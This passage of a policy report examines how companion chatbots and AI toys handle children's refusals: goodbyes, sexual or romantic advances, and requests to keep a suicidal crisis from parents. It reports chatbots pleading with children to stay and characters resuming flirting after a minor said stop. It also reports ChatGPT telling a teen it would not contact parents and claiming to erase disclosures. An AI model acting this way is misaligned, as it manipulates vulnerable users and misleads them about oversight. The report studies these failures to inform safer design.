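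- They must take effective steps to identify minors while protecting their privacy, move them to a minor mode or take other prescribed measures, and provide a way to appeal.
- The minor mode must offer time limits and regular reminders of reality. Guardians must be able to receive safety alerts, see an overview of use, block particular characters and limit spending.

The measures apply only to services that simulate a human personality and provide continuing emotional interaction. A homework tutor that does neither is not covered. A toy that introduces itself as a child's best friend probably would be, even if its maker sells it as educational. Latham & Watkins thinks the measures are unlikely to apply to providers based outside China.

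The penalties are small for a large company. Where no other law sets a penalty, a provider that refuses to correct a violation, or whose case is serious, faces a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (roughly $1,500 to $15,000). The fine can reach 200,000 yuan if the violation endangers life or health and causes harm. The authorities can also order the provider to stop the service, which would worry most providers more than a fine.

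### Break reminders in California and the European ban

California's SB 243, enacted in 2025, requires companion chatbot operators to send reminders by default to users they know are minors. At least every three hours during a continuing conversation, the operator must remind the child to take a break and that they are not talking to a human. China has a similar reminder every two hours for users of all ages.

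A break reminder helps a child who has lost track of time, but not one who tries to leave after ten minutes, because she has already decided to stop and needs the chatbot to let her go. A companion could remind a teenager to take a break at three o'clock, plead with her to stay at five past, and still have given the reminder on time. A clean exit, in which the chatbot lets the child leave without pressure, seems more valuable than a reminder because it honours her decision whenever she makes it.

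*价值嵌入与程序防御* (辛, 2026) compares a draft of the Chinese measures with laws in New York and California. According to the paper, American lawmakers let users shape these relationships and intervene mainly to prevent extremes such as suicide, while Chinese lawmakers start from users' vulnerability and build values into the product. The contrast is useful but fits rules on leaving a conversation slightly less well, because Article 19 protects a choice the user has already made, which someone who cares mainly about individual freedom should also welcome.

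The European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or social or economic situation and materially distort the person's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The ban applies whether the distortion is the system's objective or only its effect, so a toymaker could not escape it merely by showing that nobody intended the toy to plead with children.

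Significant harm is difficult to establish. One "Bummer" from a stuffed rocket is very unlikely to qualify. A companion that regularly kept a lonely 12-year-old up until three in the morning by saying it would be sad if she left might qualify, but a regulator would need to know about her sleep and schoolwork as well as the companion's replies. Under the Chinese rule, an inspector could say goodbye to the product and check whether it ended the conversation. That test is much better for ordinary cases, because most children who stay ten minutes too long suffer no significant harm but should still have been able to leave.

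### Answering "I have to go"

The toy that suggested another game to the nine-year-old could comply with article 19 by saying "Okay, bye!" and then no longer talking or listening. It should not sigh, ask why she is leaving or offer one last joke. Kumma's reminder that it would be there later seems harmless if the toy then goes quiet, although a plain goodbye is better. Grok's proposal to do something fun instead would not comply.

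Most of the difficulty lies in less explicit departures:

| What the child does | What it may mean | What the product should do |
|---|---|---|
| Asks "Can I go now?" | She thinks she needs permission | Tell her she can always go, say goodbye and stop |
| Says "I want to play with my friends" | She is leaving, or wants a game about friends | Treat it as leaving |
| Says "The dragon says goodbye" in a pretend game | The dragon is leaving, or she is | Ask once whether she wants to stop, and stop if she does not answer |
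| Says "Stop, it's dinner" halfway through a story | She is leaving but may want the ending later | Save the place without asking, say goodbye and stop |
| Walks away or closes the app | She has left | Stop, and do not call after her |

A child can wake up a toy that stops too early in a few seconds, but if it carries on against her wishes, a small child may not know how to object a second time. Designers should therefore make the toy stop when it is unclear whether the child wants to leave. The question about the dragon is an exception because ending a child's game every time a character says goodbye would be maddening.

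"Before you go" is a bad opening even for a helpful message, such as an offer to save a child's drawing, because it resembles the reply that kept adults in the conversation longest. The software can save the drawing without asking. A parent who wants ten more minutes of reading can tell the child in person, so the toy does not need to plead on the parent's behalf.

Leaving the goodbye to the language model would be unwise, because the same model can answer the same farewell warmly one day and needily the next, as Murray and colleagues found with Grok. In a more reliable design, separate software looks for signs of leaving, plays a fixed goodbye and ends the session, so the model never composes a reply. The toy should also have a physical off switch, which works even when speech recognition fails. One toy that Murray and colleagues tested listened all the time and joined in a nearby conversation.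 Walking away from such a toy does not end the session unless the microphone also turns itself off.

The company then has to test the result many times. Even if all 200 test farewells get clean goodbyes, as Flourish's did, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1.5%. If a million children each said goodbye once a day, that would mean up to 15,000 bad replies daily. The tests should include long conversations, because a goodbye usually comes at the end, when safety filters can be less reliable. Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) reports that two toys' filters became less reliable as conversations went on in PIRG's 2026 round of toy tests.

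Article 19 does not mention messages that arrive after the user has gone. A companion could say goodbye properly, then send a notification ten minutes later saying it is lonely. This would comply with the wording of the rule but defeat its purpose. Daily rewards are a milder problem. Miko 3 gives children "gems" for each day they play, so a child who stays away misses a small reward. A designer could instead let children collect the gems whenever they next return.

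### A child who leaves upset

A six-year-old tells her toy "I'm sad, bye". The toy could suggest in one sentence that she tell a grown-up she is sad, then say goodbye and stop. It should not try to find out what is wrong, because it may mishear the answer, as Gabbo did, and because she has said she is going. If the toy itself has frightened or annoyed her, leaving is the best thing she can do.

The harder case is a 13-year-old who tells a companion chatbot late at night that she can't do this any more and is logging off. She may be giving up on her homework, or she may be thinking of suicide. Article 19 of the Chinese measures requires the provider to end the conversation promptly. But Article 13 requires the provider to respond to extreme emotion with calming words and encouragement to seek help. If it finds clear signs that the user's life is in danger, the provider must also intervene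 and contact a guardian or emergency contact.

The two articles conflict only if the provider has to keep the child in the conversation to help her, and it usually does not. It can send one message with a helpline number and a suggestion that she go to someone nearby, and she can still close the app at any time. If her words indicate real danger, the provider can have a person review them and act after she leaves. Whether she may leave is a separate question from whom the provider should tell and whether she may object to that.

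A helpline counsellor may well be right to try to keep her talking, because a counsellor can judge how much danger she is in and arrange for help to reach her. A companion chatbot has much less justification for doing so. De Freitas and colleagues cite earlier research in which companion apps often answered users in a mental health crisis inadequately or even harmfully. The judges who overrode teenagers' refusals at least had a treatment that doctors expected to work, but nobody has comparable grounds for thinking that another half-hour with a companion app would protect her. If the product can connect her to a human counsellor, it should offer to do so, and she should be able to decline.

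The extra message is still an exception to the rule of stopping at once, and a company could abuse it. A child who reads "I'm worried about you, please don't go" can't tell whether a safety filter triggered it or the company wants to lengthen the session. The message should therefore direct her to people rather than back to the chatbot, and the company should send it only once, in fixed wording. The company should also record how often its filter triggers the message. If the message appears at one in ten goodbyes, the filter is probably misreading ordinary complaints about homework, and the company has another way to delay children who want to leave.

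## Saying no to sexual or romantic talk from a chatbot

A teenager may want to keep talking to a companion chatbot, but not about romance. Suppose a 14-year-old is playing out a fantasy story with the Knight, a chatbot character that another user wrote. The Knight begins to flirt, and she types "stop flirting with me". He apologises and the story resumes, but half an hour later he starts flirting again.

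The Knight's apology suggests that the system recognised her refusal but then failed to retain it, whereas a toy that talks over a goodbye may have misheard it. Probably nobody at the company decided to override her, but she still has to refuse the same thing twice.

### Tests on children's accounts

Character.AI, an American platform, lets users write characters and publish them for others to talk to. In 2025 it accepted anyone aged 13 or over. ParentsTogether Action's *Darling, Please Come Back Soon* (2025) describes tests that this parents' campaign group ran with Heat Initiative, another child-safety group. Adult researchers posed as five invented children aged 12 to 15, on accounts registered to minors, and talked to 50 characters for about 50 hours. They logged 669 harmful interactions:

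- 296 involved grooming or sexual exploitation;
- 173 involved emotional manipulation;
- 98 involved violence, self-harm or harm to others;
- 58 posed risks to mental health;
- 44 involved racism or hate speech.

The researchers counted each harmful reply separately, so one conversation could add many to the total. The grooming category was also broad, ranging from excessive praise and flirting to simulated sexual acts. But all the grooming came from characters with adult personas, and the researchers stated the child's age early in each conversation.

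These tests show that the platform would produce sexual talk for an account it had every reason to treat as a child's. They don't show how often real children encountered it. The researchers picked characters likely to appeal to each invented child, and after 15 minutes continued only with the 26 that held a lively conversation. They also raised some of the sensitive topics themselves.

The tests also don't measure what happens when a child objects, because the invented children often played along. One of them declared his love before the character did. Two details are still relevant to refusal. When the platform's filter blocked a sexual message, one character pressed the child to move to a "private chat", although the chat was already private. Other characters failed to keep track of the child's age, and one put the age of a girl who was supposed to be 13 at 17. Characters that fail to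 keep track of a user's age within a conversation can probably fail to keep track of a refusal too.

### Replika users who objected

Better evidence about objections comes from adults and teenagers who complained in public. Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi (2025), in *AI-induced Sexual Harassment*, studied Google Play Store reviews of Replika, a companion app. They collected 154,315 reviews from 2017 to 2023, discarded the very short and very long ones, and kept 35,105 negative ones. A language model then picked out possible complaints of sexual harassment by the chatbot. People checked its selection and kept 800 reviews.

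In 177 of the reviews, users described persistent advances, often after they had said "no" or "stop". Another 85 described safeguards that failed. Some users had repeatedly voted down the chatbot's flirtatious replies, and others had chosen a setting such as "friend" or "brother", but the chatbot still flirted with them. Twenty-one reviewers identified themselves as minors, including one at elementary school who wrote that the chatbot called the two of them a couple.

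Unlike the Character.AI testers, these reviewers were using the app for their own purposes. But people with a grievance are more likely to write reviews, and nobody could check the reviewers' ages or read their conversations. Harassment complaints never made up more than about 3% of a month's reviews. That figure is a poor guide to how common the problem was, since many users may have deleted the app without reviewing it.

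The reviews also suggest that the company had some control over the problem. In 93 of them, the advances led to an offer of a paid subscription, so some of the persistence may have been a sales technique. In 2023, after Italy's data protection authority intervened, Replika's developers restricted its sexual features, and complaints then fell considerably.

### How a refusal gets lost

Each time the 14-year-old writes, the software assembles a block of text containing the platform's instructions, the character's description, recent messages and perhaps some saved notes. The language model generates the Knight's next reply only from that text. Her refusal can affect the reply only if the text includes it and it outweighs whatever pushes the reply the other way. Neither study inspected the companies' software, so the four faults below are likely but unconfirmed explanations.

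**A character's description can encourage it to persist after a refusal.** If the Knight's author wrote that he "never gives up on the woman he loves", the model receives that line before every reply, whereas the girl said "stop" only once. Training can make this worse. Namvarpour and colleagues cite research that Replika's main users are young men, and warn that a chatbot tuned to their feedback may serve other people badly. The platform needs a rule that puts a user's refusal above any character's description, and it should reject descriptions that tell a character to ignore refusals. A character created by ParentsTogether Action went live at once, apparently without any safety review.

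**Role-play can make a refusal look like part of the story.** "Don't come any closer" could be the girl talking to the Knight or her heroine talking to the dragon. A model trained on many romances may treat a rejection as an obstacle for the hero to overcome. One Replika reviewer reported that the role-play stayed sexual even after they mentioned being a minor. Namvarpour and colleagues propose a foolproof safeword, which the system would never interpret as dialogue. This would help, but a child who forgets the safeword should still be able to stop the flirting with ordinary words or a button outside the story. If the system can't tell who is refusing, it should drop the romance without asking, because if it is wrong, she loses only a romantic subplot.

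**The refusal drops out of the context window.** The context window is the amount of text a model can take in at once, and a provider may send even less to save money. Suppose the software sends only the latest 8,000 tokens (word fragments) of the conversation, and an average message uses 100. After 80 more messages, the model no longer receives the girl's refusal, but it still receives the Knight's description. A larger window would postpone the problem but might not solve it. The Consumer Federation of America (2026) found that chatbot characters' safeguards weakened over longer conversations, and that two characters eventually supported a user in coming off antidepressants. The remedy is to save the refusal as a setting, outside the conversation, and supply it to the model before every reply.

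**A refusal in one session does not carry over to the next.** A companion may save the girl's name and her fondness for dragons but not what she objected to. One Replika reviewer told the chatbot they had a boyfriend and wanted only friendship, but it tried sexual talk on the second day. The setting should therefore be saved to the user's account and apply to every character she meets. It should also cover notifications, because several Character.AI characters messaged the invented children after they had left, urging them to come back. The account needs to record only that she declined romance, not the messages that led her to do so.

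A product that saves a refusal still has to enforce it. *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK)* (Saha, Yu and Wang, 2026) cites a study in which the best moderation system missed about one in three risky interactions between young people and AI. If a filter missed a third of the Knight's advances at random, and he made five in an evening, at least one would get through on about 87% of evenings. A company that relies on a filter alone will therefore fail her often, so it also has to make the Knight much less likely to make advances.

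Companies could test whether a chatbot continues to honour a minor's refusal by adapting the method De Freitas and colleagues used for goodbyes. Software posing as a 14-year-old would answer the first flirtatious message with a refusal from a fixed list, carry on with the story for several hundred messages, and return the next day to a different character. The company would record when, if ever, the chatbot resumed flirting. Such tests are rare. Saha and colleagues reviewed 100 studies of young people and AI and found that most of the safeguards were only proposals. Researchers had built few of them and evaluated even fewer.

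### Why a minor's agreement changes nothing

If a 14-year-old likes a chatbot's romantic attention and flirts back, a system that waits for a refusal will let the conversation continue. The fictional children who played along in ParentsTogether Action's tests of Character.AI didn't refuse either. People who groom children also win their agreement, using praise, secrecy and the claim that nobody else would understand. ParentsTogether Action recorded all three tactics in the chatbots' messages.

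No combination of a child's assent and a parent's permission would entitle a company to offer the child sexual talk. In other settings, a child's agreement helps to make something acceptable. For example, an eight-year-old whose mother has signed the consent form may give blood if she is willing. Gillick competence would not make sexual talk acceptable either, because Lord Scarman's test concerned treatment that a doctor was prepared to give for a girl's benefit.

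In *Risks and Consequences of Children's Use of Social AI*, Radesky, Bragg and Hiniker call for a "zero benchmark" for sexual or sensual content in social AI products that minors use. They note that children groomed online by people suffer high levels of shame, depression, anxiety and suicidality, and that teenagers are still learning what a healthy relationship looks like. They infer that a chatbot could do similar damage, partly because it can tailor its approach to the child. They acknowledge that direct evidence is limited. Even so, a company has no good reason to wait for more, because a child loses very little if a chatbot never makes sexual advances to her.

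The rule is hardest to defend for older teenagers, because it can seem odd to stop a chatbot character from flirting with a 16-year-old who may legally have sex in England. But English law also forbids teachers to have sex with pupils of that age, even willing ones, because of the power a teacher holds. A companion provider has a different kind of power. It controls what the character says, records what a teenager responds to, and may earn more if she becomes attached. A capable 17-year-old might recognise this, but the company can't reliably distinguish her from one who doesn't.

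Romance without sexual content is less clear-cut, since teenagers read love stories and have crushes without coming to harm. The main worry is dependence on a character who is always available and always goes along with what the teenager wants. That seems reason enough to stop a chatbot from acting as a minor's boyfriend, as China's rules do, but not to stop it from discussing a romance in a novel.

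Sexual and romantic talk should therefore be off by default for minors, and a minor's yes should not switch it on. If the girl tells the Knight to stop and later types "actually, it's fine", the setting should stay off. Her first objection should also count as a fault report, because the flirtatious message should never have reached her. The company should examine the Knight before other children chat with it, without requiring her to fill in a form.

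A lasting refusal still matters, because some minors use accounts that the company believes belong to adults. Common Sense Media's *AI Companions Decoded* reports that testers easily got around age gates and Character.AI's restrictions for teenagers. A 14-year-old who registers as 20 gets the adult product, where her "stop" may be her only protection. Designers should make refusals last, whatever age the account shows.

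### What Character.AI and OpenAI changed

In October 2024 a Florida mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) recounts her claim that months of intimate conversations with the company's characters amounted to grooming and caused his death. Character.AI announced new safety features for teenagers that December and again in March 2025, both before ParentsTogether Action published its report.

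Character.AI then gave up on making open-ended chat safe for minors. On 29 October 2025 it announced that it would remove the feature for users under 18 by 25 November, Fortune (2025) reported. Until then, it limited them to two hours of chat a day and lowered the limit as the deadline approached. The company also introduced age checks and said that teenagers could still make videos, stories and streams with characters. eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, confirms that the change took effect on 25 November. TechRadar's *Character.ai launches Stories to keep teens engaged* describes one replacement, illustrated fiction in which the reader chooses how the plot develops.

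Early in 2026, Character.AI settled several lawsuits over harm to teenagers. It filed for bankruptcy on 12 October, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). In December, an investment vehicle, Smirks and Pangs, won the auction for the consumer platform with a bid of more than $32 million. The company's chief executive promised in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that the new owner would uphold its safety standards. Faisal (2026) reports in *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* that a Delaware court will decide whether to approve the sale at a hearing on 7 and 8 December.

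Character.AI's sale covers old conversations as well as software. Forty-two attorneys general tried to stop it, and they say the data includes chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts, according to Harrison Dupré (2026) in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*. Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*, found that the opening bid of $10 million placed no privacy limits on the buyer. If a girl told a character to stop in 2024, a company she has never heard of could obtain both the character's advances and her objection. This is a strong reason to save a refusal only as a setting and delete the conversation around it.

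OpenAI kept open-ended chat for teenagers but restricted what the model may do in it. Under its rules for under-18s, which the Youth AI Safety Institute quotes, the model should not use romantic language, suggest that it has feelings for the user, imply that it has a body, or take part in first-person sexual or violent role-play, even if the scene is not graphic. In the Institute's tests, ChatGPT kept refusing explicit sexual role-play, although it still talked like a friend to teenagers who treated it as a person. The rules apply whether or not the teenager objects, so they would cover a 14-year-old who wanted the Knight's attention. They would not protect her if she had registered as an adult and the company never worked out her real age.

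### Fiction and sex education

Critics can fairly say that such bans take away more than sexual talk. Character.AI's change ended dragon stories along with flirting. OpenAI's rule on violence, read literally, would forbid a teenager to role-play fighting a dragon, although she could presumably still write about a heroine who fights one. A girl who enjoys making up stories with a character loses that when the company offers her plot choices instead.

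The objection about sex education is more serious. Radesky and colleagues note that adolescents ask chatbots sensitive questions because they fear a person would judge them. A crude filter may leave those questions unanswered. One Replika user complained of being unable to mention a problem that was partly sexual because the app reserved such topics for paying customers. On Character.AI, a therapist character asked one of the invented children how old she was. The platform blocked her from typing "13" but did not stop the character from encouraging her to visit an adult man she had met online.

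The companion characters were poor sources of information anyway. One that claimed to be a hotline for lesbians told a 13-year-old that she could change her sexual orientation. A chatbot can frankly explain contraception and consent, or help a girl work out how to tell a boy at school that she isn't interested, without flirting. A sensible rule would therefore forbid the chatbot to act as a romantic or sexual partner but let it discuss sex. The company should test for wrongly refused questions as carefully as it tests for sexual replies, or its staff will tend to block anything that looks risky.

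The same distinction would still allow most fiction. The Knight can fight, joke and grieve, and two characters in a story can fall in love as long as the girl isn't playing either of them. This narrower rule is preferable if the company can show that it works over hundreds of messages and on characters written by strangers. Character.AI had tried filters and teenage settings, and the children's accounts still received sexual messages. Given that record, ending open-ended chat for minors was reasonable, even though some of them lost a harmless hobby.

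KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids* reports a Berkeley bioethics professor's warning that teenagers who detached from a companion too fast might be susceptible to self-harm or suicide. Character.AI gave them under four weeks before its ban took effect. Some seem to have been relieved. Dataconomy quotes a self-described teenager on Reddit who was "so mad about the ban" but also happy that the addiction might be over. Anonymous comments can't establish how most of them coped. A company that withdraws a companion from minors could stop the romantic talk immediately, phase out the rest over a longer period, and offer a human counsellor to those who find it hard.

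## A teenager in crisis who does not want a parent told

A 15-year-old tells a chatbot that she has been thinking about suicide and asks it to tell no one, especially not her mother. The software will probably recognise this refusal because she has stated it plainly, but it is hard to decide whether the company that runs the chatbot should obey it.

If the company keeps a suicidal teenager's secret from her mother, she may die that night. Alerting her mother may stop her from confiding in anyone again, and in some homes it would put her in danger. The company can't tell from her first message how close she is to acting. In a 2023 survey by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, about one in five American high school students had seriously considered suicide in the past year, and about one in ten had attempted it. Thoughts of suicide are always worth taking seriously, but they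 are too common to prove that a particular teenager is in immediate danger.

### The death of Adam Raine

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that ChatGPT had helped him explore ways to kill himself, according to Axios' *How OpenAI's new ChatGPT parental controls work* (2025). They also allege that the chatbot encouraged him to hide his distress from his mother. On 2 September OpenAI promised parental controls, including alerts for "acute distress", as Yu reported in *OpenAI announces ChatGPT parental controls following family's lawsuit* (2025).

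In a court filing that November, OpenAI denied causing Adam's death and said ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. ChatGPT could have done so even if the family's allegations are true, since a chatbot can recommend a crisis line in one message and give dangerous help in another. If so, that would strengthen the case for alerting a parent, because a teenager who has ignored 100 referrals is unlikely to act on the next one. By October 2026 OpenAI faced at least a dozen lawsuits over users' delusions, self-harm or suicide, according to *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026), written for the Youth AI Safety Institute.

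### How OpenAI's safety notifications work

A safety notification is a message from an AI provider to a parent or another contact that a minor may be in danger. OpenAI has sent them since September 2025. OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* and an earlier help article, OpenAI's *Parental controls in ChatGPT*, describe roughly these steps:

1. A parent and a teenager link their accounts. Either can invite the other, who has to accept. Alerts are then on by default, though it may take a few hours before OpenAI can send one.
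2. Software looks for prompts that suggest a serious risk of self-harm.
3. A small team of trained reviewers decides whether there are signs of acute distress.
4. If there are, OpenAI contacts the parent by email, text message or push notification. The message names the type of concern and suggests sources of support. It includes no transcript, and the company's support staff will not supply one.

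The 15-year-old can learn from the help articles that linking lets her mother receive alerts in limited situations. Neither article mentions notifying her when an alert goes out or letting her influence its contents, so she might find out only when her mother comes to her about it.

The teenager can refuse the arrangement by not linking her account to her mother's, or stop the alerts later by unlinking. OpenAI tells her mother if the accounts are unlinked, which hints that something has changed but gives no information about danger.

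OpenAI extended the alerts twice in 2026. On 13 July it began telling parents when it bans a linked teenager's account for violent activity. According to an update to OpenAI's *Vi presenterar föräldrainställningar* (2025), the Swedish edition of its original announcement, these alerts should not apply to fiction, gaming, political discussion or general anger. In August OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) announced alerts about eating disorders, which went live on 10 September. Trained reviewers also check these alerts.

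In the original announcement, OpenAI also acknowledged that it would sometimes raise an alarm when there was no real danger, and argued that alerting a parent was better than staying silent. It mentioned contacting emergency services if there was an imminent threat to life and no parent could be reached, but it was still working out when to do this.

OpenAI's optional Trusted Contact feature lets an adult user choose one person whom the company may notify about a serious suicide concern. A 19-year-old can choose her sister or a friend, while a 15-year-old can link to only one person, who must be a parent or guardian. That restriction makes sense as a default because a parent can usually get her to a doctor, but it removes the choice that might make her most willing to accept an alert.

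### Testing the alerts

The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens*, published in October 2026, compares the product before and after its launch on 18 August. Testers ran more than 4,000 prompts, about half between 13 July and 17 August and the rest between 25 August and 28 September.

To find out what triggers an alert, they created more than a dozen free accounts with no history and linked each to a parent account. They then posed as four invented teenagers aged 13 to 17, who disclosed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating. The disclosures were explicit from the first few messages, and the conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour. No alerts arrived, although OpenAI aims to send them within an hour.

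Testers received four alerts during the rest of the assessment, in which they ran hundreds of mental health prompts over several weeks. Before the launch, an account registered to a 13-year-old triggered two alerts, one three hours after the first crisis-level message and the other three days after it. After the launch, another account registered to a 13-year-old triggered one alert about suicide or self-harm and one about disordered eating, each within an hour of the testing on that topic. Neither of these later alerts gave the time of the conversation, and OpenAI sent no more alerts as the crisis conversations continued.

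The Institute concludes that alerts seem to depend on an account's history rather than on the severity of what the teenager writes. If so, the alerts would give little protection to a girl who has used ChatGPT for homework for months and then mentions suicide for the first time.

*Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026) reports another explanation from OpenAI, that much of the testing took place before the accounts had finished linking. ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) quotes the company's claim that this made the findings "inaccurate". OpenAI told the Institute that alerts start working about three hours after accounts are linked, and updated a help article to mention the delay. The Institute found that some of its accounts had been linked for less than three hours and some for longer. Fowler adds that testers saw failures well after three hours.

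Those later failures mean that the delay can't explain every failure. But four alerts are too few to show what triggers one. The accounts that produced them had more history than the new accounts, but they had also been linked for longer and were on paid rather than free plans. The Institute also dates one alert to 28 August, three days after the second round began, which is hard to reconcile with weeks of history unless testers had used that account before. In a better test, testers would link new accounts, ask homework questions on them for a fortnight, and only then disclose a crisis. If no alert came, the delay in linking could not be the reason.

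Parents would be unwise to treat silence from OpenAI as a sign that their child is safe. The Institute found that a similar disclosure to some AI mental health apps for teenagers led to a phone call to a parent within 15 minutes, so a faster response is possible, at least for a smaller specialised product.

### What ChatGPT told teenagers in crisis

The Institute also tested the chatbot's replies, which reach the teenager immediately, whereas alerts go to the parent. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of the Institute's 390 mental-health prompts called for a crisis resource. Testers ran these on 13-year-olds' linked accounts before and after the launch.

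| What the replies to the 201 prompts contained | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referral to a specific medical or mental health professional | 68% | 58% |
| A general medical resource | 46% | 37% |
| At least one of these three | 77% | 74% |
| Encouragement to tell a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Urgent language, such as "right now" | 88% | 78% |

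After the launch, ChatGPT missed more than one in four of the referrals that the psychiatrists thought necessary, compared with 23% before. The overall difference is about six prompts and may be chance. The drop in replies naming a hotline, about 20 prompts, is harder to attribute to chance, but the teenage mode may not have caused it, because OpenAI could have changed the underlying model between the two rounds. The Institute acknowledges this, and also that it did not measure how well its scorers agreed with one another.

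The figure of one in four covers conditions from depression to psychosis. On suicide and self-harm, 88% of ChatGPT's replies contained some resource in each round, so about one in eight had none. The share naming a hotline fell from 88% to 77% on those topics, and from 63% to 3% in replies about depression. ChatGPT also gave crisis resources in reply to 27 of 30 prompts about attention disorders that needed none. A teenager who sees a hotline number every time she mentions losing her homework may stop reading it before she needs it.

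According to Fried, OpenAI replied that its own larger-scale data showed more hotline resources reaching under-18s during the period studied. This doesn't contradict the Institute's result. The total could rise while the share of warranted referrals fell if more teenagers were in crisis, or if ChatGPT gave more teenagers hotline numbers they didn't need.

The rise in encouragement to tell a trusted adult is good for the 15-year-old, because the best outcome is that she decides to tell her mother herself and nobody has to override her. But before the launch, nearly every reply to these prompts contained a question, often a check on whether she was safe at that moment, and afterwards only 13% did. That check is one of the few ways to distinguish passing thoughts from immediate danger, so a company that stops making it has less evidence for deciding whether to alert anyone.

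Two of the conversations were directly about secrecy. In one, on a 16-year-old's account linked to a parent who had alerts on, ChatGPT said it would not contact parents. That was narrowly true, because the language model cannot phone anyone, but OpenAI's reviewers can alert a parent, and a 16-year-old is unlikely to appreciate the distinction. In the other, a tester described signs of psychosis, then claimed to have been joking and asked ChatGPT not to tell anyone. ChatGPT replied that it had removed the disclosures from its memory, though it still recommended talking to an adult. Under OpenAI's own rules for under-18s, the model should not help a minor hide symptoms from a trusted caregiver.

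The Youth AI Safety Institute discloses that its funders include makers of some of the technologies it evaluates, and says it has complete editorial independence. ABC News reports that OpenAI is among the companies that fund the Institute's parent organisation, Common Sense Media. The Institute still gave ChatGPT its worst rating, "Unacceptable Risk", and called on OpenAI to keep teenagers off the product, so the funding does not appear to have made it lenient. OpenAI's objections concern the method, which the Institute describes in enough detail for others to repeat.

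### How clinicians handle the same request

Teenagers often ask doctors and therapists not to tell their parents. The usual answer is conditional confidentiality, which means keeping what the teenager says private unless she or somebody else is in serious danger.

A psychologist who follows this practice explains the limit on confidentiality at the first appointment, before the girl discloses anything. If she later mentions suicide, the psychologist asks whether she has a plan, whether she means to act on it and what has stopped her so far. If she sometimes wishes she were dead but has no plan and agrees to come back, the psychologist may keep this from her parents for now, while they work on how she could tell her mother. If the danger is serious and imminent, the psychologist tells a parent even if the girl objects.

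The teenager still has some say in how her mother is told. The psychologist can ask whether she would rather tell her mother herself, with the psychologist in the room, and what she would prefer to leave out. Her mother needs to know that she is suicidal and must not be alone tonight, but may not need to know about the break-up that came before the crisis.

The General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, takes a similar approach in *0–18 years* (2007). The Council says doctors should disclose information when this is necessary to protect a young person from death or serious harm. They should normally tell her beforehand what they plan to disclose and why, unless this would put her at greater risk. Lord Fraser likewise expected doctors to first try to persuade a girl to involve her parents.

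OpenAI has adopted some of this practice. Its alerts are meant for serious concerns, a human reviews them, and the parent receives no transcript. But it omits the parts that involve the teenager. She gets no chance to tell her mother first, and ChatGPT gave the user of at least one account a reassurance about secrecy that a careful therapist would never give.

A clinician also has advantages that a chatbot provider can't easily copy. She can watch the girl's face as she answers, she may have met the parents, and she can keep the girl in the room until one of them arrives. A reviewer at OpenAI has only text, which may be part of a short story the user is writing.

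### Whether fear of disclosure keeps teenagers silent

Ford, Millstein and colleagues (1997) tested how promises of confidentiality affected 562 students at three Californian high schools. Each student listened to one of three recordings of a doctor's appointment, in which the doctor promised complete confidentiality, promised it with the usual exceptions, or did not mention it. Among students who heard the unconditional promise, 72% said they would return to such a doctor, compared with 62% of those who heard the conditional promise and 53% of those who heard no promise. Promises of either kind also raised the share willing to discuss sensitive subjects such as sex, drugs and mental health, from 39% to about 47%.

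Honesty about the exceptions therefore has a drawback, but students still preferred an honest explanation to silence. The unconditional promise does best in the experiment because no doctor there ever has to break it. In practice, a girl who learns that OpenAI told her mother after ChatGPT promised secrecy may not trust the next adult who offers to listen.

The evidence on parental notification is stronger for contraception. Reddy, Fleming and Swain (2002) surveyed 950 girls under 18 at family planning clinics in Wisconsin. Of these girls, 59% said they would stop using some or all of the clinics' sexual health services, or delay tests or treatment for infections, if the clinics had to tell their parents they were seeking prescribed contraceptives. Contraception differs from suicide, because a girl may see nothing wrong with her decision and want only to avoid an argument. The survey also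 measured only what the girls expected to do.

Neither study involved suicidal teenagers or chatbots. Their findings make it plausible that some teenagers would say less if they expected an alert, but don't show how many, or whether those teenagers would turn to a friend, a helpline, another chatbot or nobody. A teenager who wants to avoid alerts can also easily unlink her account or open a new one with her age listed as 20, and OpenAI would then have no parent to notify. A company that alerts parents too readily may therefore be unable to alert them when it is necessary.

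A company could study this without exposing anybody's conversations. It could measure how many teenagers unlink in the month after an alert, and whether linked teenagers mention distress less often than similar unlinked ones. OpenAI has published nothing of this kind.

### When the parent is part of the danger

One of the Institute's invented teenagers, 14-year-old Amara, lived with an abusive father. Her account was linked to a parent, and she warned ChatGPT that her father would kill her if it contacted him. No alert went out. That failure may have been safer for her than the feature working as designed, since OpenAI's help articles describe no exception for a dangerous parent.

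Violence is the clearest reason not to alert a parent, but a girl might also be in crisis because she is gay and expects her parents to throw her out. An alert without a transcript would not reveal this, but her parents would still ask why she was suicidal, and she would have to invent a reason that night. Controlling parents may also be more likely to insist on linking accounts, so teenagers with something to fear at home could be overrepresented among those whose parents receive alerts.

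A doctor who suspects abuse can call child protection services, and in the United States usually has a legal duty to do so. An AI provider that has only an email address may not be able to tell whether it belongs to a protective mother or to the man the girl fears.

The company can't verify what she says either. A teenager who wants to avoid an alert could claim that her father hits her, and if that ended the company's involvement, others would learn to say it. If Amara says she is afraid of her father, the company should connect her with a crisis counsellor instead of alerting him. The counsellor can ask about home and decide whom to call. That way, she would still get help if she had made up the story, and the company wouldn't alert her father if it were true.

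### California's law on alerting parents

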